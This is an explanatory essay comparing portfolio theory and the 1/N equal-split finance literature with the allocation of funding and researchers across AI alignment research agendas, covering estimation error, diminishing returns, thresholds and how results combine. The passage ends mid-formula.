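# Why alignment research agendas differ from financial assets as objects of allocation

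## Equal splits in finance and their proposed use for alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. The field has several competing approaches and no agreed way to rank them. Money, skilled researchers and computing power are scarce, so foundations, governments and AI companies have to decide how much each approach gets. Investors face a similar-looking problem when they divide their savings among shares, and a well-known line of finance research has found that the crude rule of putting the same amount into each option is hard to beat. Some people who plan alignment research describe it as a portfolio and favour spreading effort widely. How much the finance research supports their view depends on why equal splits do well for investors.

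### Returns, risk and the best portfolio

A portfolio is a set of assets, each with a weight, which is the share of the investor's money held in it. An asset's return over a month is the percentage change in its value, including any dividends. Nobody knows next month's return, so financial theorists treat it as a random quantity. Its mean is its long-run average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean. The standard deviation, or volatility, is the square root of the variance and measures the spread of returns in percentage points. Correlation measures how closely two assets move together, on a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always together).

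A portfolio's mean return is the weighted average of its assets' mean returns, but its volatility also depends on how the assets are correlated. If two uncorrelated assets each have a volatility of 20%, an equal split between them has a volatility of about 14%, because one asset's bad months often coincide with the other's good ones. At a correlation of 0.99, the portfolio's volatility is still almost 20%, so the investor gains almost nothing by holding both.

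The Sharpe ratio measures an investment's reward relative to its risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what short-term government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of that return. An investment that earns 8 percentage points a year more than government bills, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.14. All ratios from here on are monthly.

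In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose the weights. The investor in his model likes a high mean, dislikes variance, and picks the weights x that maximize

x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx

Here μ lists the assets' mean returns above the risk-free rate, and γ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table containing each asset's variance and, for each pair of assets, their correlation times their two volatilities. The solution is x = Σ⁻¹μ/γ. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the portfolio of risky assets with the highest Sharpe ratio. This procedure is called mean-variance optimization.

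Investors don't know the true mean returns μ or covariance matrix Σ. With 50 assets, an investor must estimate 50 means, 50 variances and 1,225 correlations from past returns. Estimation error, the gap between these estimates and the true values, directly affects the portfolio weights. An equal split, or 1/N, gives each of N assets the same share and requires no estimates.

### Research agendas as assets

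A research agenda is a line of alignment research with its own assumptions, methods and people. In interpretability, researchers examine the internal activity of a neural network to find out what it represents and computes, betting that people can understand it well enough to notice something dangerous. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the bet is that an honest debater can expose a falsehood more easily than a dishonest one can defend it. In a third, more theoretical agenda, researchers try to derive safe designs from first principles, without relying on experiments with present systems. Each of these agendas could fail while the others succeed, which makes it tempting to compare them to assets in a portfolio.

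*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early statement of this idea. It was posted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Long-term safety work is aimed at future systems whose algorithms and objectives nobody yet knows, so Krakovna wanted different teams to work under different assumptions. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but at least some teams would be more likely to be right.

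Most of the post maps the assumptions. One dimension is how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments, while others tend towards theory. Krakovna also distinguishes writing a safety concept down explicitly from learning it from human feedback, and designs with a single unified agent from those with many separately trained parts. The post then identifies neglected areas, including modular systems and less popular kinds of learning algorithm. On this view, an avenue of research is worth pursuing if it helps to "cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions". Krakovna's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

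Krakovna's post argues that an area of alignment research with nobody working on it is a risk. That is a reason to give each plausible agenda something, but one agenda could still get ten times as much as another. Krakovna did not propose equal budgets or any formula for how much each agenda should get, and estimation error plays no part in the argument. The finance result goes further, because it makes equal shares the sensible default when nobody can estimate the merits of the options well enough to improve on them. The two arguments are closest in Krakovna's passing suggestion that grantmakers might hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter. A plain lottery gives each of those proposals the same chance, which for grants of one size amounts to an equal split on average.

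### Fourteen optimizers against 1/N

The standard evidence comes from *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009). They compared the equal split with 14 models of optimal portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns and found no model consistently better. They judged the models by Sharpe ratio, turnover (how much trading a strategy requires) and certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio).

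*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), the working-paper draft of the same study, describes the datasets and models in detail. The datasets were mostly portfolios of shares, such as the sectors of the S&P 500 index, ten American industries, or eight national stock markets plus a world index. The models ranged from plain mean-variance optimization, with past averages treated as the true values, to methods designed to cope with estimation error. Some of these methods pull noisy estimates towards a common value (shrinkage). Others forbid short selling (negative weights), in which an investor sells borrowed assets to buy more of something else. Several ignore mean returns and only minimize variance.

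The test used rolling windows. The researchers estimated the inputs from 120 months of data, computed each model's weights, and recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. They then moved the window forward one month and repeated the process until the data ended. These returns are "out of sample" because the weights were computed without data from the month being tested. For comparison, the researchers also computed an in-sample optimum, with weights chosen in hindsight from the whole history.

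| Dataset (number of assets) | Equal split | Optimized, in hindsight | Optimized, out of sample | Optimized, out of sample, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors (11) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| US industries (11) | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| National stock indexes (9) | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Market, size and value factors (3) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Size and value portfolios with market (21) | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
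| Size and value portfolios with four factors (24) | 0.18 | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.20 |

DeMiguel and colleagues report Sharpe ratios for the equal split and for plain mean-variance optimization. They left out the seventh dataset because its results were nearly the same as those of another. For the S&P sectors, the equal split had a ratio of 0.19. Weights optimized in hindsight would have doubled it to 0.38, but an investor who had to estimate the inputs got only 0.08. The gap between the equal split and the estimated weights could arise by chance about one time in eight, so this comparison alone would not settle much. For the industries, the national indexes and the two large sets of size and value portfolios, that probability is around 1% or less. The optimizer came close to matching the equal split only where there were three assets.

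Most of the repairs did little. For the S&P sectors, shrinking the estimated means raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.079 to 0.081. Three of the practicable strategies ranked above 1/N overall by Sharpe ratio, but none beat it consistently across datasets. All three ignored estimated mean returns and used only variances and correlations. By certainty equivalent, 1/N ranked first among the practicable strategies when the investor's risk aversion was low, but fell to the middle when it was high. DeMiguel and colleagues offered 1/N as a benchmark that any more sophisticated method should beat, and said explicitly that they were not recommending it for all situations.

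### How a small error becomes a large one

A two-asset example in the draft shows the mechanism. Both assets have a true mean return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. Since they are identical, the right weights are 50% each. An investor might know all of these values except the first asset's mean, and estimate it at 9%.

With equal volatilities, each asset's weight is proportional to its own mean return minus the correlation times the other's mean return. For the first asset that is 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08. For the second it is 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. An error of one percentage point has turned an even split into a large bet on one asset against the other. The bet earns nothing, because both assets really return 8%, but it raises the portfolio's volatility from 20% to about 26%.

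A research funder cannot hold −535% of an agenda. If the investor in the example may not sell short, the same mistake puts all the money into the first asset and does almost no harm, since the mean is still 8% and the volatility is 20% instead of 19.95%. The most extreme failures of optimization in finance therefore depend on short selling, which is impossible in research funding. Estimation error can still do harm without short selling. In the last column of the table, where short selling is banned, plain optimization does worse than the equal split in four of the six datasets. Choosing one of two near-identical assets does little harm, but an optimizer can also put too much money into the wrong one of several dissimilar assets, which does more.

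How much data would an optimizer need? DeMiguel and colleagues answered this by comparing two losses, each measured against an investor who knows the true means and covariances. Write S* for the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S_ew for that of the equally weighted one. An investor who splits equally, and who sets the total amount at risk sensibly, loses

(S*² − S_ew²) / 2γ

This loss comes from ignoring real differences between the assets, and more data does nothing to reduce it. The optimizing investor has the opposite problem. Suppose the covariances are known and the means come from M months of normally distributed returns. The errors in the estimated means then have covariance Σ/M, and after passing through the formula for the weights they cost, on average,

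N / 2γM

Each asset adds one more mean to get wrong, and each month of data dilutes the damage. Optimizing is the better policy when the second loss is smaller than the first, that is, when

M > N / (S*² − S_ew²)

With figures typical of the American stock market, S* = 0.15 and S_ew = 0.12, the denominator is 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081. Twenty-five assets then require about 3,100 months of data, and 50 assets about 6,200. The abstract of the published article gives these figures as roughly 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years. In practice, analysts use five or ten years of data.

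The numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests, because the denominator is a small difference between two small squares. If S_ew is 0.08 instead of 0.12, the requirement for 25 assets halves. With S* = 0.40 and S_ew = 0.20, it falls to about 210 months. Error in the covariances raises the requirement. For the 11 assets of the S&P dataset, using the hindsight optimum to estimate S*, the simple condition requires about 100 months, while the full version, which allows for estimated covariances, requires about 150. The rolling window held 120. Even 150 is probably too low, since weights picked in hindsight fit noise as well as signal and so exaggerate S*.

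### When the equal split loses

Optimization can beat an equal split when the return record is long, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is much better than the equal one. DeMiguel and colleagues explored these conditions in a simulated market with 2,000 years of monthly returns. Each asset's returns move with a common market factor and also vary on their own, which is called idiosyncratic volatility. The factor is itself one of the available assets, and no asset earns more than its exposure to the factor warrants.

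At a realistic idiosyncratic volatility of 20%, the best possible Sharpe ratio is 0.148, and an equal split among 50 assets gets 0.147. The equal split is hard to beat here mainly because it is already almost optimal. The researchers then raised the idiosyncratic volatility to 75%, well above the level in real markets, to make the equal split do badly. The best ratio stays at 0.148, since an investor can still hold the factor alone, but the ratio for an equal split among ten assets drops to 0.084 because nine tenths of the money goes into assets that add only noise.

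Even so, with ten assets, plain optimization needed 360 months of data to catch up with the equal split, and with 50 assets it was still slightly behind after 6,000. A cruder method, which minimized variance without short selling or estimating mean returns, did far better, reaching 0.140 with ten assets and just 120 months of data. Volatility is much easier to estimate than mean return, and in this market it was enough to identify the one asset worth holding. When one option is much better than the rest, an equal split can be very costly, and an investor may be able to identify that option by a feature that is easier to measure than its return.

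Does a longer list of options always favour the equal split? The condition seems to imply it, with N in the numerator. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* (2017) gives reasons to doubt it. The paper starts from a standard theory of asset prices, the capital asset pricing model, under which an asset's mean return depends only on its exposure to the market as a whole. If that theory holds exactly, the Sharpe ratio of the equal split is approximately

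S_ew = S_m / √(1 + σ²/(Nσ_m²))

where S_m and σ_m are the Sharpe ratio and volatility of the market and σ is the average idiosyncratic volatility. As N grows, the equal split approaches the market portfolio, which in this theory is the best there is. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, proved a similar result for a market with one common factor and otherwise diversifiable risks.

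Real assets can depart from the theory. Call an asset's extra mean return its mispricing, and let a_i be the mispricing of asset i divided by its idiosyncratic volatility. The best attainable ratio is then given by S*² = S_m² + Σa_i², with the sum running over all assets. The equal split still tends towards S_m, so the gap in the denominator of the data condition becomes Σa_i², and the condition itself becomes

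M > N / Σa_i² = 1 / (average of a_i²)

The number of months required does not depend on the number of assets. If a_i is typically 0.1, about 100 months are enough, whether there are 20 assets or 200. If it is 0.03, the requirement is over 1,000 months. A long list favours the equal split when the extra options add nothing distinctive, and competition among traders tends to keep mispricings small. The derivation assumes the covariances are known, but they get harder to estimate as the list grows. In the simulations in *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification*, which account for this difficulty, adding assets still helps the optimizer once mispricings are large enough. With market data extended to 2015, several mean-variance strategies beat 1/N. Much of the argument about alignment research will depend on the size of a_i, because nobody has shown that the true differences between agendas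 are as small as those between diversified stock portfolios.

DeMiguel and colleagues also tested a method by Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov that avoids making separate estimates for each asset. It tilts a benchmark portfolio according to a few characteristics that all the assets share, such as company size or recent performance, so only the strength of each tilt has to be estimated from the data. With ten industry portfolios, its Sharpe ratio was 0.181, against 0.139 for the equal split, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 48 industries, it was 0.225 against 0.139. With 100 portfolios sorted by size and value, it was 0.364 against 0.122, a statistically significant difference. Adding assets helped this method because each one provided more evidence about the same few tilts. But the method also traded between 66 and 143 times as much as the equal split, so trading costs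 would reduce these gains. A research funder could imitate it by scoring agendas on a few common features, but would then need past outcomes to work out how much weight to give each feature.

### The defence of optimization

The main reply was *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010), which blamed the apparent superiority of 1/N on the short rolling samples researchers had used to estimate expected returns. Optimized portfolios usually outperformed 1/N when the estimates came from longer samples, or were even just invented but plausible figures. Collins's review of the dispute, *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, repeats one of the paper's illustrations. In February 2009, just after the financial crisis, the average return on the S&P 500 over the previous 60 months was −5.66%, against about 3% for bonds. Nobody who expected those returns would hold shares,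 yet an optimizer that relies on a rolling average uses them as its expected returns.

The objection is fair if the test is meant to describe how competent investors behave. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) go further in *In Defense of Optimization*, a short restatement published 15 years after the original, and argue that the rule treats all information on returns, risks and correlations as worthless. That overstates the position of DeMiguel and colleagues, who called for better estimates and never denied their value. The restatement also describes the forecasts it criticizes as five-year extrapolations, but the main results in the 2006 draft use ten years. A check using five years gave much the same ranking. Both sides hold that the quality of the inputs determines which method does better, but they disagree about how good an investor's inputs can be.

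*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) treats that disagreement as a question of skill. It found that an investor with modest forecasting ability benefits substantially from mean-variance optimization, and benefits more as the number of assets grows. Collins doubts that many people have such ability, and cites Hsu and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that most reported gains over 1/N disappear after a correction for data snooping, which is trying many methods and publishing the ones that worked. Collins used to tell audiences that optimizers need 500 years of data, and stopped after reading the replies, but still thought that nobody had clearly shown the complex methods to be better.

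Forecasting skill is harder to check in alignment research than in finance. An investor who claims to forecast returns can at least compare last year's forecasts with what happened. Kritzman and colleagues' remedy, a longer sample, requires an existing sample to extend, which alignment research lacks.

### Newer data and newer theory

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original experiment with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and deducted trading costs of half a percent. Again, no strategy consistently beat 1/N, but they counted 19 cases in which a strategy had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio, compared with 5 in the original study. The 19 cases come from 72 pairings of strategy and dataset, tested at the 10% level, so we would expect about seven by chance if no strategy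 had a real edge. Luck would not easily produce 19, although the pairings overlap too much for an exact calculation. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the change to higher volatility in recent markets, which is consistent with the simulations.

They also let the estimation window grow, so that each month's estimates used all the data to date. For the industry portfolios, with 41 years of returns, this raised plain optimization's ratio from 0.06 to 0.39, well above the equal split's 0.22. For the S&P sectors, with only 21 years, plain optimization did slightly worse than before and stayed below the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues had also tried growing windows and seen only a slight improvement. The newer result partly supports Kritzman and colleagues on the value of long samples, and suggests that the figure of 3,000 months is specific to one calibration. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification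 in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) has since extended the dispute to digital currencies, and cites critics who think the original research design put mean-variance optimization at an inherent disadvantage.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal weights have the lowest possible variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix adds up to the same total (equivalently, when a vector of ones is an eigenvector of the matrix). Each asset then contributes equally to the risk of the equally weighted portfolio. Assets that all have the same volatility and the same correlation with one another meet this condition. The paper finds that many real datasets come close to meeting it, which would make equal weighting nearly optimal for them even if the investor knew the risks perfectly. But the condition concerns only variance, so it doesn't show how to weight options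 with different means.

When 1/N beats an estimated optimum, the result is weaker evidence for 1/N than it looks. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that the equal split can beat the estimated portfolio and still be far from the true best one. The hindsight column in the table gives an idea of the size of that gap, even after some allowance for overfitting.

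The same work reports a result that seems to suit alignment funding, though it depends on what the investor is uncertain about. Robust optimization selects the portfolio with the best worst case over a set of possible probability distributions for returns. A 2012 proof shows that as this set grows without limit, the robust portfolio converges to the equal split. An investor who knows nothing about the options and wants to guard against the worst case should therefore divide the money equally. DeMiguel and colleagues describe another robust model, in which the investor doubts the estimates of mean returns but can still use the covariances. Extreme aversion to uncertainty then leads to the minimum-variance portfolio. A funder who has no confidence in any estimate of an agenda's promise, but has a view on which agendas would fail together, is in this second position. Such a funder would give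 three agendas that rest on one shared assumption less than three full shares in total.

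## Why spread effort when variance is not the concern

Investors in Markowitz's model diversify because they dislike volatility. A funder of alignment research may not mind volatility at all, and would then need a different reason to spread effort across agendas.

### Does a safety funder care about variance?

Some AI safety researchers have taken the case for diversification directly from finance. They accept that one researcher can sensibly pursue the approach with the highest expected value, since a person can become expert in only so much. But if the whole field works only on its favourite approach and that approach fails, it has no alternative. Like Krakovna, they also cite uncertainty about future AI systems, and they add that a field with several approaches can start work before resolving that uncertainty.

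Spreading effort also avoids long periods of neglect, which matters if the harm from neglecting a problem grows faster than the time spent neglecting it. If the harm is the square of the number of years, neglecting one problem for four years does 16 units of harm, while neglecting two problems for two years each does 8 in total. None of this is an argument for equal shares. The same advocates recommend a few large bets and many small ones, with nothing for ideas that have no real connection to the danger.

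Some in the same community reply that the analogy with finance is mistaken. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance. People working on AI safety want to make an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) as unlikely as possible, and variance has no obvious place in that goal. The best allocation is the one with the largest expected reduction in risk, which depends on what each researcher is good at and on whether each extra person on an agenda adds more or less than the one before. On this view, a varied portfolio is probably still worth having, but it has to be justified by what the field learns from it rather than by reduced variance.

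A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a funder who cares only about that outcome has no reason to avoid variance. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One research programme would certainly cut it to 15%, while another has an even chance of cutting it to 10% or achieving nothing. The overall chance of catastrophe is 15% with either programme, so this funder has no reason to prefer the first. Wealth can take many values, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has a lot of money, so investors reasonably accept lower expected returns to avoid large swings. Funders who also care about smaller harms, or whose donors would leave after a run of failures, might still dislike variance.

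A better version of the original argument doesn't depend on variance. Suppose that funding the favourite agenda gives it a 30% chance of success, and doubling the money raises this only to 35%. The same extra money would give a second, independent agenda a 20% chance. If one success is enough, funding both gives a 44% chance that something works, compared with 35% for funding only the favourite. Spreading does better here because the extra money adds so little to the favourite's chance of success.

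### Constant and diminishing returns

An allocator who is indifferent to variance gains nothing by spreading effort if returns are constant. Each unit of money or effort spent on agenda i then lowers risk by the same amount, a_i, however much the agenda already has. Moving a unit from agenda i to agenda j changes the total risk reduction by a_j − a_i, so the allocator keeps moving units until the agenda with the highest a has all of them. If two agendas tie for the highest a, any split between them is equally good.

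Under constant returns, the finding of DeMiguel and colleagues about estimation error gives a variance-indifferent funder no reason to spread money equally. If the funder's estimates are pure noise, picking the agenda with the highest estimate amounts to picking at random, which has the same expected value as an equal split. If the estimates contain any real information, the pick does better on average. The equal split does better only when the estimates are actively misleading, for instance because fashionable agendas attract both high ratings and weak work.

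Diminishing returns change this. A convenient way to represent them is to let the value of spending x_i on agenda i be w_i ln x_i, where ln is the natural logarithm and the weight w_i measures how promising the agenda is. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of value. The allocator's problem is to maximize

Σ w_i ln x_i, subject to Σ x_i = B

where B is the total budget. A little more money for agenda i adds value at the rate w_i/x_i. If that rate is higher for one agenda than for another, moving money towards the first one helps, so at the best split the rates are all equal. That gives

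x_i = B × w_i / Σ w_j

Each agenda's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight, so an equal split is best only if all the weights are the same.

Suppose two agendas have weights 3 and 1, and the budget is 4 units. The best split is 3 units and 1 unit, for a value of 3 ln 3 + ln 1 ≈ 3.30. An equal split gives 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 and would need about 4.56 units, or 14% more money, to match the best split. That is fairly little extra money, given that the equal split ignores a threefold difference in promise. The extra grows when there are many agendas and one stands out. With ten agendas, one of which has ten times the weight of each of the others, an equal split needs 77% more money.

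These figures depend on how quickly returns diminish. The table keeps the weights at 3 and 1 and changes only the curve.

| Value of spending x, before weighting | Best share for the agenda with weight 3 | Extra budget an equal split needs |
|---|---|---|
| x (constant returns) | 100% | 50% |
| √x | 90% | 25% |
| ln x | 75% | 14% |
| −1/x (returns diminish very fast) | 63% | 7% |

Two funders who agree on which agenda is more promising, and by how much, could still disagree about whether it should get 63% of the money or all of it.

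The logarithm also forces the best split to give something to every agenda with a positive weight, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x) removes this requirement. With weights 3 and 1 and a budget of 4, the best split becomes 3.5 and 0.5. With a budget of 2 or less, the first agenda gets everything.

One reason to use a logarithm is that the funder may not know how hard a problem is. Suppose an agenda will succeed once total spending reaches some level, and the funder thinks that level is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100. If the funder's uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude in this way, the chance that x units are enough rises in proportion to ln x within that range. The weight on the logarithm is then larger for agendas whose success would matter more. A funder who can estimate the difficulty more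 precisely should use a different curve.

### Where the weights come from

In a talk on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt (2017) listed the factors that would go into such weights but gave no formula. The talk covers four scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. Each calls for different work. If AI is imminent, there is no time to train a new generation of researchers, so the useful people are those already in a position to act. If it is 25 to 60 years away, solid academic foundations matter more than speed.

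Cotton-Barratt wanted the community to discuss each scenario's probability, its leverage and how quickly returns diminish. Leverage is roughly how much a year of someone's work would change the outcome if that scenario turned out to be real. The product of probability and leverage can serve as w_i. A scenario with a 20% probability and a leverage of 3 then has the same weight as one with a 60% probability and a leverage of 1. With logarithmic returns, the two scenarios should get equal amounts, but a funder who looked only at probabilities would give the second three times as much as the first.

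Cotton-Barratt also warned against just choosing the scenario with the highest product, since leverage changes as people take up the available opportunities. The weights also go out of date. The talk's shortest scenario ends in 2027, so anyone who adopted its scheme in 2017 should by now have reassigned much of the weight.

Once returns diminish, errors in the weights waste money again. If the two agendas with logarithmic returns really have equal weights and the funder splits the money 3 to 1, the funder would need 15% more budget to make up for the mistake. The loss from ignoring a real 3-to-1 difference is about the same. If the funder instead gives three quarters of the money to an agenda that deserves one quarter, making up for the mistake would take 73% more budget. A funder who knows that one agenda is three times as promising as the other, but might be wrong about which, should prefer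 a 3-to-1 split to an equal one only if the guess is right more than about 76% of the time.

A variance-indifferent funder comes closest to the finance result when its estimates are doubtful, because doubt favours a near-equal split. But an exactly equal split is best only if the funder's guess is no better than a coin toss. If the guess is right 60% of the time, the expected weights are 55% and 45%, and those are the best shares.

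### Thresholds

Returns to an agenda may rise before they diminish. Research is very hard for someone working entirely alone on a subject, so the second and third people to join may add more than the first did. The critics of the finance analogy doubted that alignment research had reached diminishing returns, given how small it was compared with machine learning as a whole. That doubt is more reasonable for an agenda with five researchers than for interpretability, which has dedicated teams at leading AI companies.

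The extreme case is a threshold. Suppose each of two agendas yields nothing until it has received 3 units, and the budget is 4. Giving 2 units to each produces nothing. Giving at least 3 to one produces one working result, and the funder should choose the more valuable agenda. With 6 units, an equal split is best because it completes both. With ten such agendas and 20 units, an equal split again produces nothing, while a funder who picks six can complete them all and have 2 units left over.

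Alignment work might have a threshold of this kind if a technique reduces the risk only once it is fully mature, and maturity is very hard to reach. The field would then do best to put all its effort into safety for the technical path most likely to lead to general-purpose AI. This is the strongest argument for concentration, and it applies even when the agendas are identical, because a funder who can afford to finish only one should still pick one.

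The threshold argument is stronger when funders know where the threshold is. If they are sure it lies between 3 and 4 units, spending 2 units is a waste. If they think it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 6, then 2 units give a one-in-three chance of success and 4 units give a two-in-three chance, so returns are constant. If they are unsure even of the order of magnitude, the logarithmic curve applies and spreading is right again. Few people claim to know within a factor of two how much work an alignment agenda needs, so in practice the threshold argument is more useful for ruling out tiny grants, plausibly those too small to pay for one full-time researcher with adequate computing power, than for choosing a single agenda to fund.

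### Researchers are not interchangeable

Researchers can't move between agendas as easily as money can. An economist would say each researcher should work where they have a comparative advantage, meaning where they give up the least by not doing something else. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with three Harry Potter characters who must divide three tasks among themselves, one each. Hermione is the best at all three, but she can do only one, so the group has to find the assignment that gives the best total result.

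The same reasoning applies to two researchers and two agendas. Suppose the first researcher would produce 10 units of useful work a year in interpretability or 6 in debate, and the second would produce 4 in either. If each agenda needs one person, assigning the first to interpretability and the second to debate produces 14 units a year, while swapping them produces 10. Both assignments put one person on each agenda, so headcount alone doesn't show the difference.

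Differences in skill can easily outweigh differences in how promising the agendas are. A researcher who is three times as productive in interpretability as in theory should stay in interpretability unless an extra unit of theoretical work is worth more than three times as much. Comparative advantage therefore spreads researchers across agendas only when their talents vary. If most of them trained for the same agenda, it favors concentration, and an equal split would move many of them to work they do less well, at least until researchers with different training arrive.

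Comparative advantage also affects the choice of problems within an agenda. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and began choosing the most important problems according to its comparative advantage. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described proxy tasks on today's models, with results that the team can check by experiment. Skilled people moved to different work without leaving their field, and a budget that listed only "interpretability" would have shown no change. The agenda is therefore a rather coarse unit for deciding who should do what.

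Cotton-Barratt extended the idea to people at different times. If transformative AI is many decades away, later researchers will see the concrete technical problems more clearly than anyone can now. Present researchers are better placed to build institutions and communities, which need time to grow. A funder who expects a long wait could therefore give very little to a promising technical agenda now and leave it to later researchers.

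### Trying things to learn about them

A funder who can change course has a further reason to support more than one agenda. Suppose the funder has ten units to spend, one at a time, with constant returns. Agenda A reliably produces 5 per unit. Agenda B has a 30% chance of producing 10 per unit and a 70% chance of producing 1, and spending one unit on it reveals which. B averages 3.7 per unit, so a funder who had to commit all ten units at once would choose A and get 50.

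A funder who spends the first unit on B gets 3.7 from it on average. There is then a 30% chance that the remaining nine units go to B and produce 90. Otherwise they go to A and produce 45. The expected total is 3.7 + 27 + 31.5 = 62.2, about a quarter more than the funder gets from A alone. The trial is worthwhile even for a funder who doesn't mind variance, because B's value is uncertain. If B were certain to produce 3.7 per unit, the funder should spend everything on A. A mean-variance investor counts unpredictability against an option, but a funder who can learn and switch may benefit from seeking it out.

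The trial in this example uses one of the ten units. Splitting all ten equally in advance would produce only 43.5, which is worse than ignoring B. So information is a reason to make small early grants to many uncertain agendas, then larger grants to those that do well. Equal shares might be a reasonable way to run the first round. But the example makes learning unrealistically easy. If B's true value became clear only after eight units, the funder would have little left to redirect.

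Advocates of diversification point to the early years of AI safety research. Researchers then put a very large part of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, partly because it is more general than ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Few of them worked on deep learning more broadly, where much of the progress came. If more had done so earlier, they would have produced results sooner and given the field a better idea of what to work on next. The lesson is less clear now than it seemed in 2022, because reinforcement learning has since become central to training the strongest language models. The early researchers may have been right that reinforcement learning would matter but wrong to work on it first. Either way, more early work on deep learning would have helped them find out.

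### The field's split and one funder's split

The benefit of diversifying goes to the investor who does it, so an investor has no reason to hold only shares just because a neighbour holds only bonds. Alignment research is different because everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, whoever paid for the work. The x_i in the formulas should therefore be the total that all funders spend on agenda i.

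Suppose other funders already spend 3 units on one agenda and 1 on another, the two agendas have equal weights, and a newcomer arrives with 2 units. The newcomer does the most good by giving both units to the second agenda, which brings each total to 3. An equal split would leave the totals at 4 and 2. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer who split equally would need about 2.3 units to do as much good as 2 units given to the second agenda alone. If the weights were 3 and 1 instead, the existing split would already be right, and the newcomer should copy it by giving 1.5 and 0.5.

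A donor too small to affect the returns on any agenda faces nearly constant returns, and so should give everything to the agenda with the highest w_i/x_i, even if the donor believes the field should be diverse. A specialist who gives a few thousand dollars a year might do best to fund one project that large funders can't easily assess, such as theoretical work that takes years of background to follow. If many small donors each do this in their own specialty, the field ends up with a varied portfolio even though no single donor has one. Each donor runs a high risk of backing a failure, which would disappoint the donor but wouldn't add to the danger the world faces.

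Cotton-Barratt similarly advised individuals to work out how the community departs from its ideal portfolio and then ask what they are well placed to do about it. In theory, if everyone estimates leverage correctly and keeps updating as others act, their separate choices add up to that portfolio. In practice, they can easily overshoot. If two newcomers with 2 units each see totals of 3 and 1, and both give everything to the second agenda, the totals become 3 and 5. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when many people with correlated opinions independently conclude that one agenda is the most important and all move to it.

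Funders also react to one another. Say the original funder, who spends the 3 and the 1, believes the first agenda deserves three quarters of the field's money. After the newcomer brings the totals to 3 and 3, the original funder moves its 1 unit from the second agenda to the first. The totals are now 4 and 2, the same as if the newcomer had split its money equally and the original funder had not moved any. To avoid this, the two would have to share their plans and talk about why their weights differ, which is why Cotton-Barratt wanted the community to discuss its ideal portfolio collectively.

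## How the results of several agendas combine

The return on a portfolio is the weighted sum of the returns on its assets, so if one company goes bankrupt, shares in the others still contribute whatever they earn. The formulas for alignment funding in the previous section also added up the value of each agenda regardless of what the others achieved. But the value of one research result can depend on other results. A second working method for detecting deception may be worth little to a developer that already has one, and even a perfect method is worth little to a developer that has no way to fix the deception it finds.

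A composition rule is the function that combines the results of separate agendas into one overall outcome. It can affect the best split of resources among agendas as much as their merits do.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists met this problem when they studied public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. They usually assumed that the amount available to a community is the sum of what its members provide. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule the amount available is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the 1983 article, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min x_i.

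Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so extra height anywhere else protects nobody. The rule tends to apply when each contributor has a veto over the total, as with people who each look after one link of a chain. The best-shot rule tends to apply when anyone's effort might win a single prize of overwhelming importance. Alignment seems to fit both descriptions to some extent.

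Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used a constant-elasticity formula that contains all three rules:

G = (Σ β_i g_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

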